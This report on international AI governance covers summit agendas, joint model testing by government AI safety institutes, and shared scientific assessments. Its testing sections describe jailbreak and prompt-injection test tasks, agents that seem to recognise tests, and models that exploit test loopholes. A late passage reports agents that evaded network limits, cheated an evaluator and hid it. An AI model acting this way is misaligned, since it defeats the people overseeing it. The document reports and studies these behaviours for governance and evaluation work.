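A declaration is weak because a government can do almost anything without clearly breaking it. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the New Delhi text for setting out principles without accountability, and calls for processes at Geneva that can outlast one summit. Policy Circle's *AI Impact Summit 2026 puts deployment ahead of slogans*, an Indian commentary, found the declaration "useful, but limited". The declaration gave India a diplomatic result, but the same few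 actors still controlled the chips, cloud computing and frontier research.

Joint projects are relatively easy to check, because anyone can see whether a report came out or whether two AI safety institutes ran a test. This is why Dennis and colleagues wanted the Paris summit to hear progress reports on the company safety frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the institutes' network. They thought that locking in earlier promises might matter more than adding stronger ones, because governments that felt pushed too hard, especially the new US administration, might leave.

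But governments tend to pick projects that nobody objects to, and the hardest questions can go unaddressed. Cuéllar notes that a promise to test models leaves open which tests to run, how much outsiders take part, and who sees the results. Even a perfect joint test wouldn't settle whether a government may stop a company from releasing a model that fails it.

A project can also be specific but have little to do with severe risk. At the New Delhi summit, AI companies committed to share anonymised findings about how people use their products and to improve evaluations in many languages. Both commitments are useful, and outsiders can check them more easily than a promise to pursue trustworthy AI. But a company could keep both without learning anything about whether its next model might escape human control.

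Some proposals combine warnings about AI risks with practical measures. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched a report in Geneva in July 2026 that calls for cooperation on extreme risks and lists measures such as common safety standards and tests of frontier models before deployment, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report, Calls For Global Rules On* (2026). The report also shows that not all Indian opinion favors a broader agenda.

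### The Oxford Martin proposal

Velasco and colleagues tried to design a summit that would satisfy both sides. The Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford published their memo on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors include researchers from British, American and Chinese institutions and from Google DeepMind. Not all of them endorsed every recommendation.

The memo compares three scopes. A summit could cover only the governance of "advanced AI", meaning systems at least as capable as today's most powerful ones. This would concentrate effort on severe risks but might look too negative. A summit could also cover the opportunities those systems create, such as faster scientific discovery and fairer access, as the Seoul summit did. Or it could add subjects that aren't specific to advanced AI, such as misinformation in general, as France was doing. The memo raises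 the concern that this widest scope would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summit into disputes about social media.

One proposal is to split the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance and safety of advanced AI. Its core group would have perhaps 16 members, including the United States, China and the EU, and the leading AI companies would be participants or observers. If governments wanted to issue a political declaration, they should concentrate on this track. Track 2 would deal with AI in the public interest and admit many more countries, and the host would set its agenda.

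The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika", a term from the G20, so that each host does not have to start again. They would follow a multi-year roadmap, much as three successive presidencies of the EU's Council share an 18-month programme. The core group would choose hosts two years ahead. Between the annual summits, its ministers and technical experts would hold a meeting to check progress on earlier promises, discuss the latest science and prepare the next summit.

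These proposals all have drawbacks for a host. Under the two-track plan, it would lose control of the part of the agenda that matters most for the declaration, and would have to deal with guests who resented being outside the core group. In a troika, it would have to bargain with two other governments, possibly larger ones, and would have less freedom to respond to new developments. An interim meeting would require more planning, and any extra meeting is a burden for poorer countries. The proposed small permanent staff would need funding every year. In return, a host would get longer notice, experienced help and a set of half-finished projects to complete.

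The plan doesn't settle how far a shared agenda would bind a summit's host. A committee of Track 1 members would set that track's agenda, but hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables". If a shared roadmap had included risk thresholds in 2025, France could still have left them out, though it would have had to explain itself to two partners first. The membership list also fits poorly with the recommendation to use neutral venues, since only Track 1 countries could bid to host and Switzerland isn't among the 16 suggested members.

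Some of what Velasco and colleagues wanted has happened, though not necessarily because of their memo. Summits now take place roughly once a year, and governments know the hosts up to 2028. But the two tracks they proposed do not exist. In their July 2026 update, they argued for the tracks again, so that wider public participation would not detract from sustained work on frontier AI.

### How the arguments fare at Seoul and New Delhi

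Seoul is the best evidence that a wider theme and specific safety work can go together. Governments added innovation and inclusivity to safety as priorities there, and still got safety commitments from companies, a plan for their institutes and a task on risk thresholds. But they had not widened the agenda very far, and the ministers kept a separate session for safety. The UK, as co-host, also had its own Bletchley projects to protect. Cuéllar thinks the companies agreed partly because people adopt a technology faster when they trust it. The wider theme explains none of this, so Seoul supports only the claim that a somewhat wider agenda does no harm when somebody protects the safety work.

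Companies can also fail to keep a specific promise. IAPS found in 2026 that several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit.

The New Delhi summit mostly supports the case against a broad agenda. Governments left frontier AI out of the declaration, and the companies' commitments were much weaker on severe risk than those made in Seoul. But the summit did produce a specific commitment on usage data. Abhishek Singh, one of its lead organisers, had told Transformer beforehand that he wanted AI companies to share data on how people use their products so that governments could plan retraining, and the companies committed to something close to this. He was less eager about safety. He said that frontier risks were still up for discussion, but also that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that the worst had not come true.

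A host whose agenda has seven themes could still get a concrete result on a subject it cared about. This fits Ray's view that a host's commitment, resources and priorities determine how a summit turns out. The number of themes probably matters less than whether the host wants a safety project and assigns someone to deliver it.

A broad agenda may have helped to bring the United States back. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) treats the US endorsement of the New Delhi text as a possible sign of openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. But the text never mentions frontier AI, so the US gave up very little by endorsing it. Four summits are also a small sample, and American politics changed at the same time as the agendas, with a new administration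 taking office three weeks before the Paris summit.

### Whether summits are worth holding

Some observers doubt that a large summit can do this work under any agenda. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House during the New Delhi summit, called the summit "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas", though better than no summit. The article recommends "splintering to scale", in which scientists, standards bodies and regional groups would work out solutions in small meetings, and governments would later spread them through the large ones. The breadth of a large summit would then matter less, because governments would use it to adopt finished work. This helps only if the host is willing to take up the smaller groups' solutions.

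Cuéllar views the summits more favourably. His list of achievements so far includes the network of AI safety institutes, the UN's scientific panel, companies' plans for managing the risks of their models, and transparency laws in New York and California. This overstates the case for summits, since the UN General Assembly set up the panel and state legislatures passed the laws. Cuéllar also admits there is no assurance that developers will test every model that could help build dangerous weapons before releasing it.

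An unnamed governance expert defended the summits more simply, telling Transformer that if something terrible happens around 2029, governments will be grateful to have a summit series already running. That is a real benefit even without a good declaration every year, but it requires the officials and scientists who understand frontier models to keep coming. Brookings described the New Delhi summit as more of a trade show than a policy conference, which would make it a poor place to manage a crisis.

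The argument is now about the 2027 summit in Geneva. Contributors to a Swiss consultation in April asked for practical governance and tools that would stay useful after the summit, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026). In July the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

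Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, wants more than that. In a November 2026 *Parldigi direkt* column in Inside IT, he asks for standards, independent testing, and an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, such as exists for nuclear energy and large banks. He proposes that Switzerland's national test institute for cybersecurity examine AI models, much as the country's Spiez laboratory examines chemical and biological agents. Members of every parliamentary group have submitted a motion for this kind of ambition and the money to support it. The Swiss government was hesitant at first but now recommends that parliament accept the motion.

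## How do governments test AI models together?

A small group of governments already have a public institute that examines AI models, and Switzerland would join them if it gave an institute that job. Ten AI safety institutes and similar offices belong to the Network, and they carried out three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. They learned more about testing than about the models, because institutes that gave the same test to the same model got different results. They have published no exercises since then and have been writing guidance on how to test instead.

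### From Seoul to San Francisco

In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, the US and UK institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and considered exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. The Seoul statement of intent extended this kind of cooperation to a larger group. Several governments were still setting up their institutes. The EU had no institute but had suggested that the European Commission's AI Office could do the same job, CSIS noted.

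The institutes launched the Network in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined although it had not signed at Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed there but did not become members in their own right. The Network still has the same ten members.

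Their mission statement covers research, testing and guidance. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the launch meeting dealt with AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) and risk assessment. Members brought more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI, and the results of a first joint test, according to the fact sheet *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses the American institute.

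### Why two tests of one model can disagree

Governments could in principle test models separately and exchange the results, but this works only if the results are comparable. Competent testers can get different scores for the same model, because it has no single true score.

A tester sends the model a set of prompts, collects the answers and scores them, making choices at each step. The prompt may include a few solved examples, or tell the model to reason step by step before it answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. A length limit can cut off an answer before the model reaches its conclusion. The language of the prompt and the tools available to the model also affect the results. A model that can run programs may solve problems that it can't solve in a chat window. The company that hosts the model may also run a compressed copy that performs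 worse than the original.

Scoring adds more variation. A simple program can check for an exact answer, but a person or another AI model has to judge whether a long reply gives real help with a crime, and their judgments often differ.

Testers also differ in how much effort they put into capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do when someone uses it well, for example by trying many prompts and keeping the best. An institute that spends a month on this will usually find more ability than one that spends an afternoon.

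If one institute finds that a model helps with cyberattacks and another doesn't, ministers need to know whether the model behaved differently or the institutes tested it differently. A company that dislikes the worse result can also easily blame the testing until someone shows that different methods didn't cause the conflict.

In 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, that separates two kinds of comparability. Scoring should always follow the same criteria, but the way testers obtain the answers may vary, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another is able to do. Identical prompts are right for comparing prompts, but often wrong for finding out the most that each model can do.

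Chance also affects the results. In an invented example, two institutes each give a model 200 harmful requests. One records refusals in 90% of cases and the other in 84%. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 0.066

The difference is therefore 6 points, with a margin of error of 6.6 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 12.6 points. Because that range includes zero, the institutes cannot conclude that their results differ. If they had used 1,000 requests each and found the same percentages, the margin would be 2.9 points and the range about 3 to 9 points, so they could conclude that the results differ.

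They still wouldn't know why, because the formula accounts only for random sampling error. If one institute's software had cut long replies short and counted them as refusals, testing more requests would make its result more precise but still wrong. To find such an error, the two teams have to compare their code and read each other's transcripts, roughly as the Network's members did in their first exercise.

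### Three exercises in nine months

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two for leakage and fraud, two for cybersecurity, all unnamed |
| Subject | Maths, reading, performance across languages | Harmful requests; cybersecurity | Agents: data leakage and fraud; cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14 in one test | 10 | 9 |
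| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| US role | Co-lead | Input to the cybersecurity analysis | None |

The US, UK and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the first exercise, a pilot, in October and November 2024, and their technical staff met weekly. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, a report by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes three public tests of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The network's members admitted that two of the tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. But they wanted to study the testing process, and an easy test suits that purpose because competent testers should agree on the results.

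In their first results for the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore recorded 89.9% correct answers, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. All three had given the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they shared their code and read the transcripts together, they found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed answers of different lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

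On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the UK scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7. The scores differed because the teams chose to prompt the model differently, not because any of them made a mistake. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two used basic ones. Singapore gave the model four examples, and the others gave none. Because the teams varied several things at once, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

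In the third test, the US institute compared the model's performance in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the examples of reasoning in the prompts were in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers and made languages the main subject of their next exercise.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

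The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, dealt more directly with safety. It mainly tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in Telugu or Kiswahili. Singapore ran the tests, and institutes with speakers of each language checked the results. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

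The institutes started with about 700 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). They translated these into nine other languages, creating over 6,000 new prompts, which they gave to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run. A third model then labelled each response acceptable or unacceptable, and people reviewed the labels.

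Human evaluators judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. The models did worst on jailbreaking. For at least one of them, only about half of the responses to jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. The two models differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili, so the language alone doesn't explain the failures. On privacy, responses in English were worse than those in several other languages, which surprised the institutes.

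The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In the most common type of disagreement, a response opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked if it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what kind of hair the test needed and recommended getting legal advice. The judge passed the answer, but the human reviewer did not.

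These disagreements are larger than many of the differences between languages. If the institutes had relied on the judge alone, they could have mistaken its errors for a pattern in the models' behaviour.

Translation also caused problems. The Canadian institute translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by Canadian law, and some prompts stopped making sense. One involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Helping someone copy the poem may count as a failure in one country and be acceptable in another. Most languages had few reviewers, and the results came from a single run in each language.

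The UK led a separate strand on cybersecurity. It ran Mistral Large ten times on each of the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench test, in English and Korean, and ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French test. This time the members agreed on prompts and software in advance, which saved them much of the debugging they had done in November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' short report, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), gives no scores for this strand and warns against treating any of the exercise's results as a sign that a model is unsafe or fit for release.

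The US had a much smaller role than in the pilot. It contributed to the cybersecurity analysis, according to the same report, but it is missing from the lists of participants given by Vij and colleagues and by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a series of steps and use tools to carry them out. The results came out in July 2025, at the time of a Network meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the tests on data leakage and fraud, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. These tests added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The UK led the tests on cybersecurity.

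*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in the first strand. In some, the user directly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were harmless requests with a trap in them, such as a list of tweets to post, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents couldn't do any real damage.

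On average, one model passed 46% of the tasks and the other 23%, far below the rates in February. Seah and colleagues think the lower rates may point to greater safety problems with agents, though they caution that the models and tasks were different. The pass rates are also an imprecise measure of safety, because an agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing a harmless task, or by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. Better models might make fewer such errors but do more harm when they fail.

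Two AI judges did worse than the single judge in February. They disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. One task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges rated this harmless. In most languages, they were more lenient than the human reviewers.

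A few agents wrote as if they knew they were in a test. One was told to create a false identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. It did so, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Suspecting a test may lead an agent to behave better, or to take more risks because it thinks nothing is real, and either weakens the test.

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tried to find out which settings affect test results. They ran two open models on Cybench and Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. They varied the temperature, the amount of text a model could produce, the prompts and the tools, while keeping everything else constant.

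Most of these changes had little effect, and the choice of test mattered far more. The better model succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on Intercode and about a tenth on Cybench. Increasing the amount of text from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) made almost no difference. When the agents lacked one of their tools, they usually found a workaround, such as running the same commands through another program.

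Temperature was the exception. Between the lowest and highest settings, one model tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, and its average score fell by 39%. The other model hardly changed, probably because its remaining settings already limited how far it could stray from the likeliest words. (UK AISI's summary attributes the fall to the wrong model, apparently by a slip.)

The institutes also found faults in the tests. In one Intercode task, the instructions gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach, so both agents failed all ten times. The institutes found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In a test of hacking ability, these errors are more worrying than ones that inflate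 scores, because they make a model look less dangerous than it is.

The United States did not take part, although the exercise used a version of Cybench that the US institute had written. Neither Seah and colleagues nor *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the United States as a participant.

### Who runs the tests

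*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports a search that had found no exercises after the third by October 2026. It also records what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the main tests and wrote the tools for analysing them. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the third.

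There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya's role grew from reviewing answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Lack of money can't fully explain Kenya's record, since Canada is a rich country with a similar one.

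Adan and colleagues concede that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully, and that Kenya and Canada may have preferred these roles. Dividing up the work is also a sensible way to run a joint project. But an institute that never runs the models may be unable to repeat a test or check a result it doubts. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no member from India was there to notice this. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise.

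### The new name

In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The announcement by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It said a good deal about trust and adoption, and used the word "safety" only in the old name.

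The US institute, which had hosted the meeting, had changed its name earlier in 2025 from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It says it aims to use the Network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It also promised to keep arguing for US interests there.

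Two months later, before the New Delhi summit, the members published eight points on which they had agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Choose settings that fit the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use.
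- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
- Give estimates of uncertainty, and test under realistic conditions.
- Take different languages and cultures into account.

Few evaluators would object to any of these points, but several come from the joint exercises. Members and companies did not settle the harder questions, including whether a test should start from a "risk model", an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. That is a large question for a group that began as a network of safety institutes. Some evaluators use a risk model, while others noted that many evaluations don't measure risk at all.

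### The best-practice document

The members turned the eight points into more detailed guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not develop, and built on a draft guide from NIST. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) divides the advice into four parts.

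The first topic is the purpose of an evaluation and the choice of a test. An evaluator should define the ability precisely, then check that the test measures it and is neither too easy nor too hard. The second topic is comparability, including the distinction between obtaining answers and scoring them.

The third part covers how to draw out a model's abilities without being misled by the results. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts and reports the best score may only have found the prompt that happens to suit those questions. To avoid this, the members recommend splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, roughly 70 to 80% for refining the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final result. They call failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and serious mistakes in this work.

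The last part covers running the test, keeping records and finding faults. It advises evaluators to start with small trial runs, keep full logs, and compare AI judges with human reviewers on a sample of answers. It also advises them to look for cheating, since models sometimes search for the answers online or delete a check they would fail. This advice could have prevented several problems in 2024 and 2025, such as the misnamed file and the answers that hit a length limit.

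Three institutes also published papers on questions raised in San Diego. Singapore's paper covers testing whole AI systems, such as a customer service assistant with access to company files, instead of the model alone. It recommends realistic test environments and measuring both the result and how the system reached it. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about methods while withholding dangerous details, such as test questions on chemical weapons or successful jailbreaks. The French institute advises evaluators with little time or money to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with quick tests and go deeper only where those find something.

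### Does "measurement" leave out safety?

The new name may make people suspect that governments have turned a safety project into a service for companies that want to sell AI and governments that want to use it. The scope of the best-practice document gives this some support. The members left out tests of safeguards, agents, and how a model tends to behave, as well as studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. These evaluations would show most directly whether a model might assist an attack or act against its users' wishes. The members had already jointly tested safeguards and agents in 2025, so the guidance covers less than their own exercises did.

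The members say they may cover these areas later and plan to turn to agents next. The name also arguably matters less than it seems. Under the old name, the Network's first joint test was on school maths, and in all three exercises the members put methods ahead of results. A rule about separating practice questions from final ones is just as useful for testing knowledge of pathogens as for testing algebra.

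Supporters can also point to the United States, whose institute missed the July 2025 exercise but hosted the December meeting and supplied much of the groundwork for the guidance. A government that had taken "safety" out of its own institute's name might not have done this for a network of safety institutes. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the US never formally left the group. The US government has also sometimes kept safety work while dropping the word. In 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of a consortium of about 280 members that advises it on AI, but one of the consortium's six working groups deals with chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

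In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) counts the Network among the most tangible policy innovations of the summit series. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to link the institutes with the UN's scientific panel so that more countries have a say in what gets measured.

The critics' stronger evidence is that the members have stopped running joint exercises. They completed three in the nine months to July 2025 and published none in the following fifteen months. Writing guidance together is joint work, but its purpose is to let each institute test on its own by the same rules, which is coordination. In the exercises, by contrast, the institutes shared code, read each other's transcripts and caught mistakes that none of them had noticed alone. If the members ran a fourth exercise using their new methods on a current model,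 the complaint about the name would be much weaker.

### Questions that testing leaves to governments

Even with better testing methods, governments still have to decide which risks are acceptable. If a model refuses 90% of 1,000 harmful requests, it complies with 100 of them. A government might tolerate that for requests about pirated software, but even one useful answer about nerve agents could be too many. Two institutes can therefore measure the same refusal rate and still advise their ministers differently.

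Reviewers make value judgments when they decide what counts as a failure. In the third exercise, they had to consider whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on such cases before testing starts. That makes the scores more consistent, but countries with different privacy laws may still choose different answers.

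A joint test can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers may miss one because they used a poor prompt, a faulty computer or too little time, or because the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. Governments also keep some of the most sensitive tests to themselves, so joint tests won't cover every severe risk.

Most of the models tested in the exercises so far were open-weight models that the public could already download, so a bad result would have come too late to prevent their release. In the later exercises, the institutes did not disclose which model earned which score, so a buyer could not use the results to pick the safer one. The institutes also never set a score below which they would object to a model's release.

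## What science and research do governments share?

Governments share reviews of the scientific evidence on AI much more readily than they share money or laboratories. About 30 countries have nominated experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report, and the UN has its own scientific panel. In Singapore, researchers from 13 countries, including staff of several AI safety institutes, agreed on a list of research priorities. Joint funds for safety research exist but are small, and most of the large sums governments have announced around the summits are for developing AI in general. Governments have not yet built a shared laboratory for AI safety.

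These kinds of joint work require different commitments from governments. A government that joins an assessment of the evidence has to nominate an expert and put up with conclusions it may dislike. It can contribute to a list of research priorities by sending a few specialists to a conference. Pooling money is harder, because a finance ministry has to pay for work that may go to another country's scientists. Governments that share a facility must also agree on a site, many years of funding, and who may use the equipment and see the results.

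| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly, 2025 | Singapore conference, 2025 |
| Who writes it | A team chosen by the chair | 40 experts appointed by the Assembly | More than 100 conference participants |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Technical research on safety |
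| Latest work | February 2026 | September 2026 | July 2026 |
| US government | Backed the first edition, not the second | Voted against the panel | Not among the contributors |
| China | Nominated an adviser | Supports the panel | A state research academy took part |

### The International AI Safety Report

An assessment reviews existing research and judges how strong the evidence is. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) considered the Bletchley summit's support for an assessment led by Yoshua Bengio more important than the creation of the first two AI safety institutes. The UK government wrote the rules for the assessment, drawing on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but they have no such power over the AI report.

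The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the chair the final say on the scope, writers and wording. More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil-society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The chair tries to reach agreement with this panel and decides alone if that fails. Panel members who still object to the near-final version can't remove text, but they can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

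This procedure is fast and avoids diplomatic negotiation. The UK government published an interim version in May 2024, six months after Bletchley. However, no government has committed itself to the findings, and Bengio and colleagues include a disclaimer saying so. The rules also forbid policy recommendations, which helps governments that disagree about regulation support the same text but also lets ministers praise the report without committing to any action.

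The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each about two weeks before a summit. The first also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. For the second, Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects and concentrated on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. They kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, so the report still covers more subjects than the summit that commissioned it. They also added forecasts and scenarios, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

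One of their main findings was that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof.

A yearly report on AI quickly goes out of date. The UN panel found in July 2026 that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. At that rate, complexity grows three- to eightfold in the twelve months between two editions. Bengio's team published two interim updates in 2025 to keep up.

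The United States backed the first edition. Bengio said that the US commented on drafts of the second but declined to support the final version, and it is not listed among those that nominated advisers, while China, India and the EU are. Giving the chair the final say had the advantage that the writers didn't need American approval to publish. But most frontier developers are American, so the US government has the most power to act on the findings, and it now has less of a stake in them.

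The report also depends heavily on the UK. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide its secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for it. In 2026 the UK institute still provided the secretariat, together with Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio is based.

### The UN panel and its brief on loss of control

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel and the yearly UN Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Two Americans still sit on the panel, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN meetings.

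The UN General Assembly set rules to keep the panel balanced and independent. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. As with Bengio's report, governments can't veto the findings and the members make no policy recommendations. Because the Assembly helps choose the members, the panel has a stronger claim to represent the whole world, but appointments also become political. Ukraine abstained because it suspected that the expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest. The UK urged the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish those rules. China wanted them to treat help for poorer countries as a core issue.

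The panel sent its preliminary report to all 193 UN member states in July 2026. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, said the report included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel still warned that nobody can guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. It also found that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and that many countries can't evaluate the most advanced systems on their own.

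The members can also write short reports on single subjects. They published the first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It covers an incident between May and July that year, when AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around limits on their network access and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps. The agents were looking for the answers to their own test, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

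The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. All three were present in the incident. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

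The panel relied on disclosures from the two companies, an investigation by the evaluation group METR and earlier research. This allowed it to publish within about two months of the incident, much faster than a yearly report. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It described safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any of them. Hindustan Times still reported the brief as a call to change how governments regulate AI, which suggests that readers may see recommendations in a brief even when it is barred from making them.

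### Did the assessments change what summits discussed?

The best evidence that an assessment has influenced a summit comes from Seoul, where ministers discussed the interim version of Bengio's report and were more specific about severe risks than governments had been at Bletchley. But the UK both commissioned the report and co-hosted the summit, so severe risks might have come up anyway.

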